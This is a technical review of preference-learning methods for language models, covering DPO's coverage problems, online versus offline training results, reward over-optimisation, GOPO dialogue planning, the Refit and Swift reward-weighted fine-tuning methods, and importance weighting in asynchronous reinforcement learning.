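The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of the two replies in a pair has changed. If the parcel dataset compares only A and B, the optimum gives them probabilities of 0.28 and 0.38. A policy that gives them 0.028 and 0.038 has the same loss, and the remaining 93% of its probability can go to any other reply, including nonsense. The KL penalty in the original objective would rule this out, but the DPO loss is computed only on replies in the data.

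Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the problem remains even when DPO learns the rewards of the recorded replies almost perfectly. In their counterexample there are three possible replies, and the reference model produces only the first two. If the implicit rewards of those two are slightly too low, their probabilities no longer add up to one, and the third reply gets the rest. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards moves 9.5% of the probability to the third reply, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Real language models give every string some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large rather than infinite.

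Song and colleagues distinguish global from local coverage. Global coverage means that no policy can make any reply more than C times as probable as the reference model does. DPO needs this to guarantee a good result. Online training with a reward model needs only local coverage, which applies the same limit just to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Online training stays in that region because it measures the divergence on its own samples. The local limit can still be very large, so the theorem shows that the online guarantee is never worse, but not how much better online training will be.

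DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected replies less likely, so probability must be moving to replies outside the data. Whether this helps depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues simulated 100 replies described by 16 shared features. The preference data covered only half of the replies, and the best reply was in the other half. DPO raised the best reply's probability while lowering that of the preferred replies in the data, because what the model learned about the shared features also applied to replies outside the data. In a second simulation, the replies shared no features, and DPO still raised the average probability of replies outside the data, although it had no information about their quality.

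The proposed remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, against 69 for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the second-turn score from 7.89 to 7.41 out of 10, while HyPO lowered it only to 7.75. HyPO still did worse on the summaries than PPO did in published results, so controlling the divergence accounts for only part of online training's advantage.

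### Offline and online training compared

The first comparisons, in 2023, favoured DPO. Its summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time according to GPT-4, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. These experiments changed both the algorithm and the source of the samples, so they don't isolate the effect of training offline.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training with the same loss, changing only the samples. It follows a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which a fixed "gold" model stands in for human judgement. The gold model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters,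 trained directly on these pairs using the IPO loss. For the online policies, the researchers first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new replies during training, so both kinds of training started from the same judgements.

At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which makes the result more convincing. They did not equalise the amount of computation, which is greater for online training.

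They then saved every pair generated during the online runs, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs barely improved on the ordinary offline results, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A lack of variety in the offline data therefore can't explain the whole gap. Low quality can't explain it either, because pairs generated by the finished online policy hardly improved the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model.

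Order mattered less when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning reply, and the shuffled data then worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also benefited more from shuffled data on two of three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly as policies grew.

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO itself and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics as well as the chat prompts described earlier. They varied how often they updated the model that produces the replies: never (offline DPO), every few steps (semi-online DPO) or at every step (online DPO). For chat, they paired the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and they paired a random correct reply with a random incorrect one.

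They also trained with GRPO, which keeps the scores. It gives each reply its reward minus the average reward for replies to the same prompt. If one of eight mathematics replies is correct, that reply gets 0.875, and if seven are correct, each gets 0.125. In both cases, DPO trains on a pair with one correct reply and one incorrect reply.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
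| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 scores are percentages of correct answers, and GPT-4o judged the two chat tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement in mathematics, but only a quarter of its improvement on AlpacaEval. When the model generating the responses was updated every 100 steps, training reached 58.9% in mathematics but became unstable in chat. The researchers describe semi-online and online results as similar. An older GPT-4 judge's Arena-Hard scores of 59.4 and 60.1 support this, but GPT-4o's scores on that test differ by 7 points. The measured effect of a ten-step delay therefore depends on the judge.

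DPO and GRPO were close overall, with each ahead on some tests, so discarding the size of the reward did no clear harm when fresh samples were available. The size may still be useful. Choosing the best and worst of several replies relies on the scores and tends to produce pairs with a large gap, which avoids many near-ties such as 5.1 against 5.0.

Repetition may explain part of offline DPO's deficit in chat. Training went through all 1,000 prompts in only 32 steps, so a run of up to 1,500 steps could train on the same replies dozens of times. The researchers kept the best checkpoint of each run, which limits this effect.

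### What fresh samples can add

It is not obvious why online training helps when its reward model is fitted to the same preferences that offline training uses. The reward model can't contain more information about what people prefer than those data do, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online training, which fits a reward model and then finds its best policy, can reach the same solution as offline training, which fits the policy to the preferences directly. This holds when optimisation is exact and policies and reward models match one to one, so that every reward the reward model can represent is also the implicit reward of some policy.

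They argue that the gap arises because judging a reply is often simpler than writing one. A reward model may need only a few rules to recognise a good support reply, such as whether it names a delivery day and matches the order, while a policy must also choose every word. With limited data, a simple reward model is easier to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Offline DPO searches among all policies that fit the recorded pairs, including many that fit them for complicated or accidental reasons. Reinforcement learning can have this advantage even if the reward model and the policy use the same kind of network.

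Swamy and colleagues trained summarisation models with the DPO optimiser in both conditions, so differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the comparison. They found evidence against explanations based only on better regularisation, easier optimisation or more varied reward-model data, but did not rule out that these factors contribute. Tang and colleagues' results fit the explanation, because their preference models classified pairs more accurately than offline policies of the same size. However, the preference models saw both replies at once, which may have made their task easier.

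The argument applies less directly to Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Their mathematics checker has access to the reference answers, and their chat reward model came from outside the experiment. Each new reply therefore received a judgement that the offline data did not contain, which is an advantage even if judging replies is no easier than writing them.

Work from 2026 mostly supports using fresh samples but adds conditions. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, DPO on current samples again beat DPO on old ones and improved steadily over several rounds, while existing methods sometimes got worse. The paper also proves that combining policy samples with pairs chosen carefully before training can be enough for convergence in two rounds. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping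 what a model already does, since it can only compare replies that the model produces. For example, if a chatbot never offers to look up a parcel, fresh samples won't reveal that customers would like it to.

Training on fresh samples also requires a judge that stays reliable. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies labels from a small model, weighted by the model's confidence. The method works well offline, but online training may give worse results unless the developer keeps updating the judge as the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model also became less accurate as the policy moved away from that model's training data.

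*OffSeeker* (2026) makes the most direct case for staying offline. It trains an agent to do research on the web, where each attempt is slow and expensive. The model writes several complete attempts at each task, and the developers pair each of the two best with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. They discard pairs whose scores are equal. DPO training starts from the same model that wrote the attempts, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding about useful offline data.

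### Too much optimisation of an imperfect reward

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation, in which a policy's measured reward rises while the quality of its replies falls, also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

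As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. With weak regularisation, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from there. A formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reward models described the curve well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. R is highest when log d = a/b − 1, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump shape more firmly than this formula.

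The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest did so only a little under IPO. Small models also relied more on length, which is an easy feature to learn from people's choices. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove the decline. Within each model size, a policy's accuracy at ranking recorded pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its own summaries, and so was its training loss. Developers therefore can't use either measure to decide when to stop training, and need people or an independent judge to compare new replies.

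Training online doesn't remove the problem. Tang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their online policies, although the peak was higher. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, replies generally grew longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, so the researchers chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length. Online DPO on chat alone also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and did slightly better on chat than the model trained on chat alone.

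### Preferences over whole conversations

DPO can also compare two complete conversations by adding up the log-probability ratios of the model's replies in each. The person's words cancel, as they do in the importance weight. But the derivation no longer holds exactly, because the model controls only its own turns. A single label for the whole conversation also still makes it hard to assign credit to individual replies.

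*Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by separating strategy from wording. Its method, GOPO, uses two models. A planner reads the conversation, along with labels for the customer's intent and emotion, and selects up to five skills from a fixed list. A second model then writes a reply that must follow the plan.

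Despite its name, GOPO trains its planner on a score rather than on pairs. The score is a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the planner's list of skills matches one prepared by a teacher. Skills near the top of the teacher's list count most, and a skill loses value if the planner places it later. Suppose the teacher's plan is to ask for the order number, look up the parcel and name the delivery day. These skills are worth 7, 3 and 1 points, and the formula divides each skill's points by 1, 1.58 or 2 depending on whether the planner places it first, second or third. The teacher's own order earns 9.39 points. Swapping the first two skills earns 7.92, so the reward is 7.92/9.39, or 0.84. The planner learns from this number by policy gradient, and the number preserves much more information than a label marking one plan as better than another.

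The writer's reward is a weighted sum of scores from GPT-4. A combined reward gives the planner's score more weight as the conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues describe this reward as tied to business results, but its components measure agreement with a teacher and a language model's ratings, not whether a customer bought anything.

The main test measures whether the model identifies what the customer needs, provides the information and guides the customer to the next step, and it gives more credit for doing so early. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of shop dialogues and on the MultiWoz bookings.

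| Training | Mgshop | TmallBrand-A | TmallBrand-B | MultiWoz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.679 | 0.669 | 0.613 |
| Supervised | 0.836 | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| PPO | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| GOPO | 0.924 | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.754 |

GOPO did better than PPO on all four, although the difference on MultiWoz was tiny. The experiments do not include DPO, so they can't show whether a reward for the plan works better than comparing replies or conversations.

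The planner's contribution is also uncertain. In a 14-billion-parameter version, removing the planner lowered the score from 0.948 to 0.937 on Mgshop and from 0.851 to 0.802 on TmallBrand-A. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5, which had no training for this role, lowered the Mgshop score to 0.738. On that dataset, the writer therefore did much worse when it had to follow an unsuitable plan than when it had no plan.

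## Refit and Swift: weighting whole conversations by their reward

A good question early in a conversation can lead to a better answer several turns later, so researchers who train models to ask clarifying questions often score the conversation's outcome. Two methods from 2024, STaR-GATE and ACT, use such scores to select good conversations or replies to train on. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues at Adobe Research (2025) object that these methods "do not fully utilize the reward signal". Their two alternatives, Refit and Swift, multiply the ordinary supervised update for each conversation by that conversation's reward.

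### Two earlier methods for clarifying questions

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) trained a model to find out what a user wants before answering. A request for a pasta recipe, for example, calls for a different answer if the user is vegetarian. GPT-4 invented 110 personas and wrote an ideal answer for each pairing of a persona with a request. The model in training then questioned a second model that played the persona. The reward was the log-probability that the original model gave to the ideal answer after reading the conversation, so the reward was higher when the persona's replies made the ideal answer easier to predict.

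For each pairing, the program simulated ten conversations of up to three turns and kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these, used the fine-tuned model to generate new conversations, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on answers from the previous round's model. Because the reward is used only to rank the ten conversations, one that wins narrowly counts as much in training as one that wins clearly.

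*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead applies DPO to single turns. In its method, ACT, the model chooses at each turn whether to ask or to answer. The recorded reply starts as the winner, and the loser is a reply that Gemini wrote to do the opposite. During training, the current model also writes a reply. If it asks when it should answer, or the reverse, its reply becomes the new loser. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation to the end and a program checks the final answer. The model's reply becomes the winner if that answer is good enough and the loser if it is not. ACT therefore uses the outcome only as a pass or a fail, but a pass can depend on what happens several turns later.

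On questions about financial tables, with 50 training examples, ACT's answers after a clarifying question scored 57.2 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 43.5 for supervised training and 35.6 for DPO on the fixed pairs. Much of ACT's advantage therefore came from the new samples and simulated outcomes, which plain DPO lacked.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained their own versions of both methods on a fixed set of conversations. Their version of STaR-GATE selects the best conversations once. Their per-step method, StepDPO, labels the better and worse replies at each step by the reward of the conversation that followed. Neither version gets new conversations as the model improves, so the experiments compare ways of using one dataset and do not show whether Refit or Swift would beat the original methods.

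### A lower bound on the expected reward

Write c for a whole conversation, μ(c) for its probability under the logging policy and π(c) for its probability under the policy in training. Refit removes the need for the importance weight u = π(c)/μ(c) by using the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u and is an equality only at u = 1. If no reward is negative,

E[r(c)], with c drawn from π = E[u · r(c)], with c drawn from μ

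≥ E[r(c) · (1 + log u)] = E[r(c) · log π(c)] + a constant, with c drawn from μ

The constant depends on μ but not on π, so training can ignore it. The other speaker's words contribute a term that does not depend on the model's weights, which leaves this update for each conversation:

r(c) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the model's reply at turn t and hₜ is the history before it. Every reply receives the reward of the whole conversation. A developer who can only upload examples to a commercial fine-tuning service can get the same effect on average by repeating conversations in proportion to their rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a conversation with a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being included.

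The bound equals the true expected reward when π = μ, so any policy with a higher bound than the logging policy also has a higher expected reward. The guarantee does not extend to comparisons between two improved policies. If a policy makes a conversation ten times as likely, that conversation's contribution to the expected reward grows tenfold, but its contribution to the bound grows only by a factor of 1 + log 10, or about 3.3.

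### The policy that Refit aims for

On a fixed dataset, the bound is highest when π(c) is proportional to μ(c) · r(c). Le Roux and colleagues derive the same target policy for any training that uses non-negative rewards as weights. This policy's expected reward is the logging policy's average reward plus the variance of the rewards divided by that average, so Refit gains most when that variance is large relative to the average.

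The figures in the table come from applying the formulas to the parcel example (rewards of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C), not from the published experiments. "Best of 3" means drawing three replies from the records and training on the one with the highest reward.

| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logging policy) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Best of 3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
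| Filter, reward at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Refit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Best of 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Filter, reward of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit, after adding 9 to every reward | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Refit does better than the lenient filter but worse than the strict one. Both filters ignore the size of the reward, so using more of the reward's information does not necessarily produce a higher reward. However, the strict filter trains on only a tenth of the records here, and it favours lucky conversations when outcomes depend on luck. If the reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, Refit and filtering are identical.

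Mukherjee and colleagues consider it an advantage that Refit needs no threshold for a high reward. But as with any reward weighting, the results depend on where the reward scale has its zero. In their experiments, the reward was a rating from 0 to 10, divided by 10, so a conversation rated 8 counted only a third more than one rated 6.

Mukherjee and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier methods "do not directly optimize for rewards", and they present their own as doing so. Refit's objective includes the reward's numerical value, but the policy that maximises the objective is usually not the one that earns the most reward. A policy that always gives reply C earns the full reward of 1, but Refit's bound for it is minus infinity because it gives no probability to the rewarded reply B.

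*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves more generally that, without a KL penalty, training of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged only if it uses importance weights for whole sequences, at least wherever the reward differs from the baseline. Refit omits those weights, so it would move a policy that always gave reply C back towards B. The proof assumes that nothing random happens between the model's tokens, which is true of Mukherjee and colleagues' main experiments because a script supplies the other speaker's lines.

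### Swift and its negative weights

Swift generates several conversations for each question and normalizes their rewards as GRPO does, by subtracting the group's average reward from each one and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become −1, 0 and 1. Mukherjee and colleagues introduced this normalization to reduce noise. Refit uses the raw rewards, so if they all lie between 9 and 10, its updates are about ten times as large as they would be after subtracting 9, although the differences between conversations are the same.

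Standardisation also removes some information that Refit keeps. Rewards of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 become −1, 0 and 1 too, so a trivial difference on one question has as much influence as a large difference on another.

A conversation that scores below average now has a negative weight, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality behind the lower bound. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far Swift's objective can be from the expected standardised reward. This upper bound includes the largest possible value of u − 1 − log u, which grows without bound as the probability of a recorded conversation approaches zero.

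Swift's objective has no finite maximum for the same reason. In the parcel example, the standardised rewards are −0.75, 0.75 and 2.24. Multiplying them by the recorded frequencies gives the objective

−0.45 · log π(A) + 0.22 · log π(B) + 0.22 · log π(C)

Every tenfold cut in the probability of A adds about 1.03, however small that probability already is. As the probability of A approaches zero, the best split of the remaining probability is half for B and half for C, which gives an expected reward of 0.75. By this calculation (again not from the paper), Swift is slightly ahead of Refit, provided that training can lower the probability of A without side effects.

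In a neural network, the same weights produce every reply, so making one reply less probable is likely to affect others. Le Roux and colleagues describe the negative term as a destructive force on the model's parameters that eventually ruins its output. This is less of a problem in on-policy training, because the model rarely samples replies it has made improbable, whereas training on a fixed dataset keeps repeating them. Stopping early limits the damage. Swift has no KL penalty, so its result depends on when training ends, and the published settings use four passes through the data.

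Cao and colleagues analyse a remedy that needs no importance weights. It applies the usual KL penalty, replacing each reward with r − β · log(π/π₀), and then subtracts the average penalised reward for the same question. At the KL-regularised optimum, the penalised reward is identical for every reply. In the parcel example with β = 0.5, it is 0.38 for A, B and C, so all three weights become zero and the policy stops changing. The developer has to choose β, and their guarantee for finite data requires records that cover every candidate policy.

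### Accuracy with a scripted teacher

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They drew 500 multiple-choice questions, 400 for training and 100 for testing, from each of six datasets: ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQA (science), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects), CoSQL (database queries) and MathDial (mathematics tutoring). The untrained model produced three conversations per question at different temperatures (degrees of randomness).

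Each conversation had three turns. A scripted teacher asked for first thoughts, then a deeper analysis, then a final answer. The script stayed the same regardless of what the model wrote. GPT-4o, which saw the correct answer, rated the conversation on five criteria and gave an overall score, which was used as the reward. No people rated the conversations. In "thinking mode", the model also had to put its reasoning between special tags.

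The table shows the percentage of correct final answers in thinking mode. The "distilled" row is STaR-GATE with an extra step in which one model learns to imitate another.

| Training | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQA | CoSQL | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 49.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 64.7 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 79.2 | 51.7 | 14.7 |
| StepDPO | 64.0 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 81.9 | 52.5 | 14.7 |
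| STaR-GATE | 69.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 4.7 |
| STaR-GATE, distilled | 75.8 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 49.2 | 11.7 |
| Refit | 78.9 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 91.6 | 65.0 | 8.7 |
| Swift | 79.9 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

Swift was best or joint best on four of the six datasets. On SciQA it beat STaR-GATE by more than 10 percentage points, but the distilled version came within about 2 points of Swift, which is inside the margin of error. The comparison with plain DPO is less informative, because that baseline learned only to answer the original question without a conversation.

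The evidence for weighting is weaker in the standard mode, which doesn't use the thinking tags. Averaged over the six datasets, Swift answered 66.2% of questions correctly, Refit 64.2% and STaR-GATE 64.1%. STaR-GATE beat Swift on ARC, 79.7% to 77.8%. DPO did best on MathDial with 21.0%, compared with 9.7% for Swift, but both scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The weights cannot easily explain the large gains over the untrained model. On ARC in thinking mode, the untrained model answered 37.7% of questions correctly, and its conversations had an average rating of 6.47. Even if GPT-4o had given every correct conversation a perfect 10, correct conversations would carry only 58% (0.377 × 10/6.47) of the total weight in similar training data, yet Refit's model answered 79% of questions correctly.

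Part of the gain may come from learning to end with an answer in the required form. The untrained model scored below chance on CoSQL and MathDial, and in one published ARC conversation its last message does not state which option it chose. The experiments lack a useful control, supervised training on all the conversations with equal weights. In the customer-service experiments, such a control achieved much of the improvement on some datasets.

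Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 samples also raised Refit's accuracy on ARC, from 67% to 76% in standard mode and from 73% to 75% in thinking mode.

### The reward that training was meant to increase

GPT-4o's overall rating is the quantity that Refit and Swift use as their reward, and training did not reliably increase it. These are the average ratings in thinking mode:

| Training | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQA | CoSQL | MathDial |
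|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 5.87 | 5.99 | 7.00 | 5.65 | 2.01 |
| STaR-GATE | 6.67 | 5.34 | 6.01 | 7.08 | 5.28 | 2.46 |
| Refit | 7.12 | 5.59 | 5.84 | 7.64 | 4.91 | 2.38 |
| Swift | 7.19 | 5.59 | 6.16 | 7.61 | 4.87 | 1.88 |

The untrained model has the highest rating on MMLU and CoSQL, and Refit and Swift each fall below it on three of the six datasets. In standard mode, Swift rates above the untrained model on all six datasets and Refit on four. Refit's theoretical guarantee does not rule out ratings below the untrained model's, because it concerns exact averages over the logging policy's conversations, whereas the models here were trained on a few hundred questions and tested on others.

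GPT-4o's ratings also conflict with the models' answers. On CoSQL, Swift chose the correct query 65% of the time and the untrained model 20%, yet GPT-4o rated the untrained model higher for accuracy (6.17 against 5.56). In a published MathDial example about grass seed for a lawn, Swift's first two replies discuss a different problem, about hours spent watching television. GPT-4o still gave this conversation 5 out of 10 and the untrained model's conversation 3.

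To check for bias, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the ARC evaluation with Claude 4 Opus as the judge, and Swift and Refit again did best. However, STaR-GATE and the untrained model have the same accuracies and standard errors as in the GPT-4o evaluation, and their ratings are either unchanged or lower by exactly 0.5 or 1. The other methods' accuracies did change, so the check does not provide a reliable comparison with STaR-GATE or the untrained model.

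### When the model asks the questions

In a second set of experiments, the model asked the teacher one question about an answer option, reasoned about the response and then gave its final answer. The teacher was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some scripted lines. The reported standard errors correspond to 50 test conversations per dataset.

On OpenBookQA, Refit answered 28% correctly, Swift 24%, StepDPO 20% and the untrained model 10%. On SciQA, Swift answered 26% correctly, Refit 24%, the distilled STaR-GATE 14% and the untrained model 6%. Refit and Swift scored highest on both datasets, but did no better than guessing. The untrained model again had the highest overall rating on both. Mukherjee and colleagues report no result here for the ordinary version of STaR-GATE, although it was designed for clarifying questions.

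These questions may also be a poor test of the skill, because a multiple-choice science question usually contains everything needed to answer it. In the original STaR-GATE experiments, the user had preferences that the model could discover only by asking.

Refit did better than Swift in longer conversations. With ten scripted turns on OpenBookQA, Refit got 13 of 15 answers right and Swift got 9. The sample is too small to show whether Swift's negative weights were responsible.

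### When one label per conversation is enough

Refit and Swift give every reply in a conversation the same weight, but the conversation's score may contain enough information to separate good replies from bad ones. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies the case in which each step has a hidden reward and the recorded score is the sum of these rewards. Its method fits a reward for each step so that the totals match the recorded scores, then passes the fitted rewards to an ordinary offline algorithm. The paper proves that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps H.

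Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many extra conversations a learner needs when it has only total rewards. To come within ε of the best policy in conversations of H steps, it needs a number proportional to H⁴/ε², compared with at least H³/ε² when it has the reward for every step. With ten steps, a learner with only total rewards therefore needs about ten times as many conversations. Their algorithm, OPAC, also assumes low values where the data leave them uncertain.

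Refit weights whole conversations by their total reward, without estimating how much each reply contributed. Suppose a good opening and a good closing are worth one point each. The records contain equal numbers of three conversations: good opening with bad closing, bad opening with good closing, and both bad. A learner that fits a reward to each reply can infer that combining the two good replies would score 2 points. Refit gives equal weight to the first two conversations, imitates them, and scores 1.

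The inference works only if the value of a closing does not depend on the opening. Both theories measure coverage by the ratio of how often the target policy takes an action in a given state to how often the logging policy does, and the number of conversations needed grows with this ratio. In dialogue, the state includes the whole history, and the records never contain a good closing after a good opening, so the ratio is infinite and the basic theorems give no guarantee.

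Ren and Xie prove nearly the same guarantee for pairs of conversations labelled better and worse, as long as the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Turning rewards into preferences therefore need not be as wasteful as Mukherjee and colleagues suggest, unless a program always labels the higher-scoring conversation as better.

Learning from whole-conversation rewards can fail badly when the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, such as a support call in which one wrong decision means the customer gets no refund. If the recorded conversations were produced by choosing at random between a right and a wrong option at each step, almost all of them fail, and it is impossible to tell from a failure which step was wrong. In the worst case, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate on a task with H steps takes at least 2^(H−2)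 conversations, which is 256 for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty.

If a developer can continue a conversation several times from the same point, they can compare the outcomes to estimate how much each reply helped. Jia and colleagues prove that a reply's advantage, measured under any policy, can serve as its step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using Q-values as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. A developer can estimate the advantage this way with a simulated user, but a log of real customers contains only one continuation of each conversation.

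## Importance-weighted policy gradients: reusing old samples in large-scale training

Refit and Swift leave out the importance weight, but most large-scale training keeps some approximation of it. The samples come from a slightly older copy of the model being trained, and the generation software can record each token's probability, so the logging policy is known. Most experiments train models on mathematics, where replies run to thousands of tokens and a program checks the answer. The main test on chat is in *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

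### How online training becomes off-policy

Developers usually spread each batch of replies over several updates, so only the first update uses fresh samples. With eight updates per batch, the last one uses replies generated seven updates earlier.

Lag also builds up because some replies take much longer to generate than others. One slow answer can hold up a whole batch, so asynchronous systems let some processors generate while others train (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) separate the updates made while the model is still writing a reply from those made while the finished reply waits in a queue. Several versions of the model may write parts of one long reply, so discarding replies by age alone removes mostly long ones, which tend to answer harder problems. Their method discards replies only when the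 queue is too full, and gives less weight to the lag from writing if the model's probabilities for the early part of the reply have hardly changed. On mathematics, it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

Even a reply used for training immediately is slightly off-policy, because developers use different software to generate text and to train the model. Using one program for both would waste time, since Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a popular generation library produced text 12 times faster than a popular training library. The two programs do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the model weights are identical. The difference is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks (the experts), because a rounding error can change which experts process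 the token.

A token's importance weight is therefore a product of two ratios:

π/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π/π_old)

Here μ_old is the old model as run by the generation software, π_old is the same model as run by the training software, and π is the current policy. The first factor measures the software mismatch, and the second measures staleness.

### Why the exact weight fails on long replies

The weight of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' ratios, and this product can be far from 1 when every ratio is close to 1. Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size:

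ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four replies with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one reply has a weight of 10 and the other three each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.6.

Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a token's probability has typically changed by a few percent. Their mean is −0.00125, which makes the weights average 1. For a reply of T tokens, the effective share of the samples is exp(−0.0025 · T).

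| Tokens in the reply | Effective share of samples | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 4,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 |

These figures are illustrative, because real ratios are neither independent nor normal, but they show how quickly the weights become uneven as replies get longer. At 4,000 tokens, a few replies with very large weights determine the update, and the typical reply contributes almost nothing.

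The last column also shows that most long replies get a small weight, even though the average weight is 1 at every length. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, observe that full-reply weights usually shrink with length, and they welcome this because it leads to shorter reasoning. In a chatbot, this side effect would favour short replies whether or not the reward did.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with samples up to ten updates old, using full-reply weights capped at 8. The effective sample size shrank and then collapsed, the policy moved abruptly away from the one generating the samples, and accuracy fell sharply.

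### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio, ρ = π/π_old. For each token they maximise

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip limits the ratio to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A is the advantage. PPO estimates it for each token with a second model that predicts rewards, while GRPO standardises the reply's reward within its group, as Swift does, and gives the result to every token in the reply.

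With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% in a good reply or fallen by more than 20% in a bad one. There is no limit in the other direction, so if a token in a bad reply has become three times as likely, training still pushes it down, with a weight of 3.

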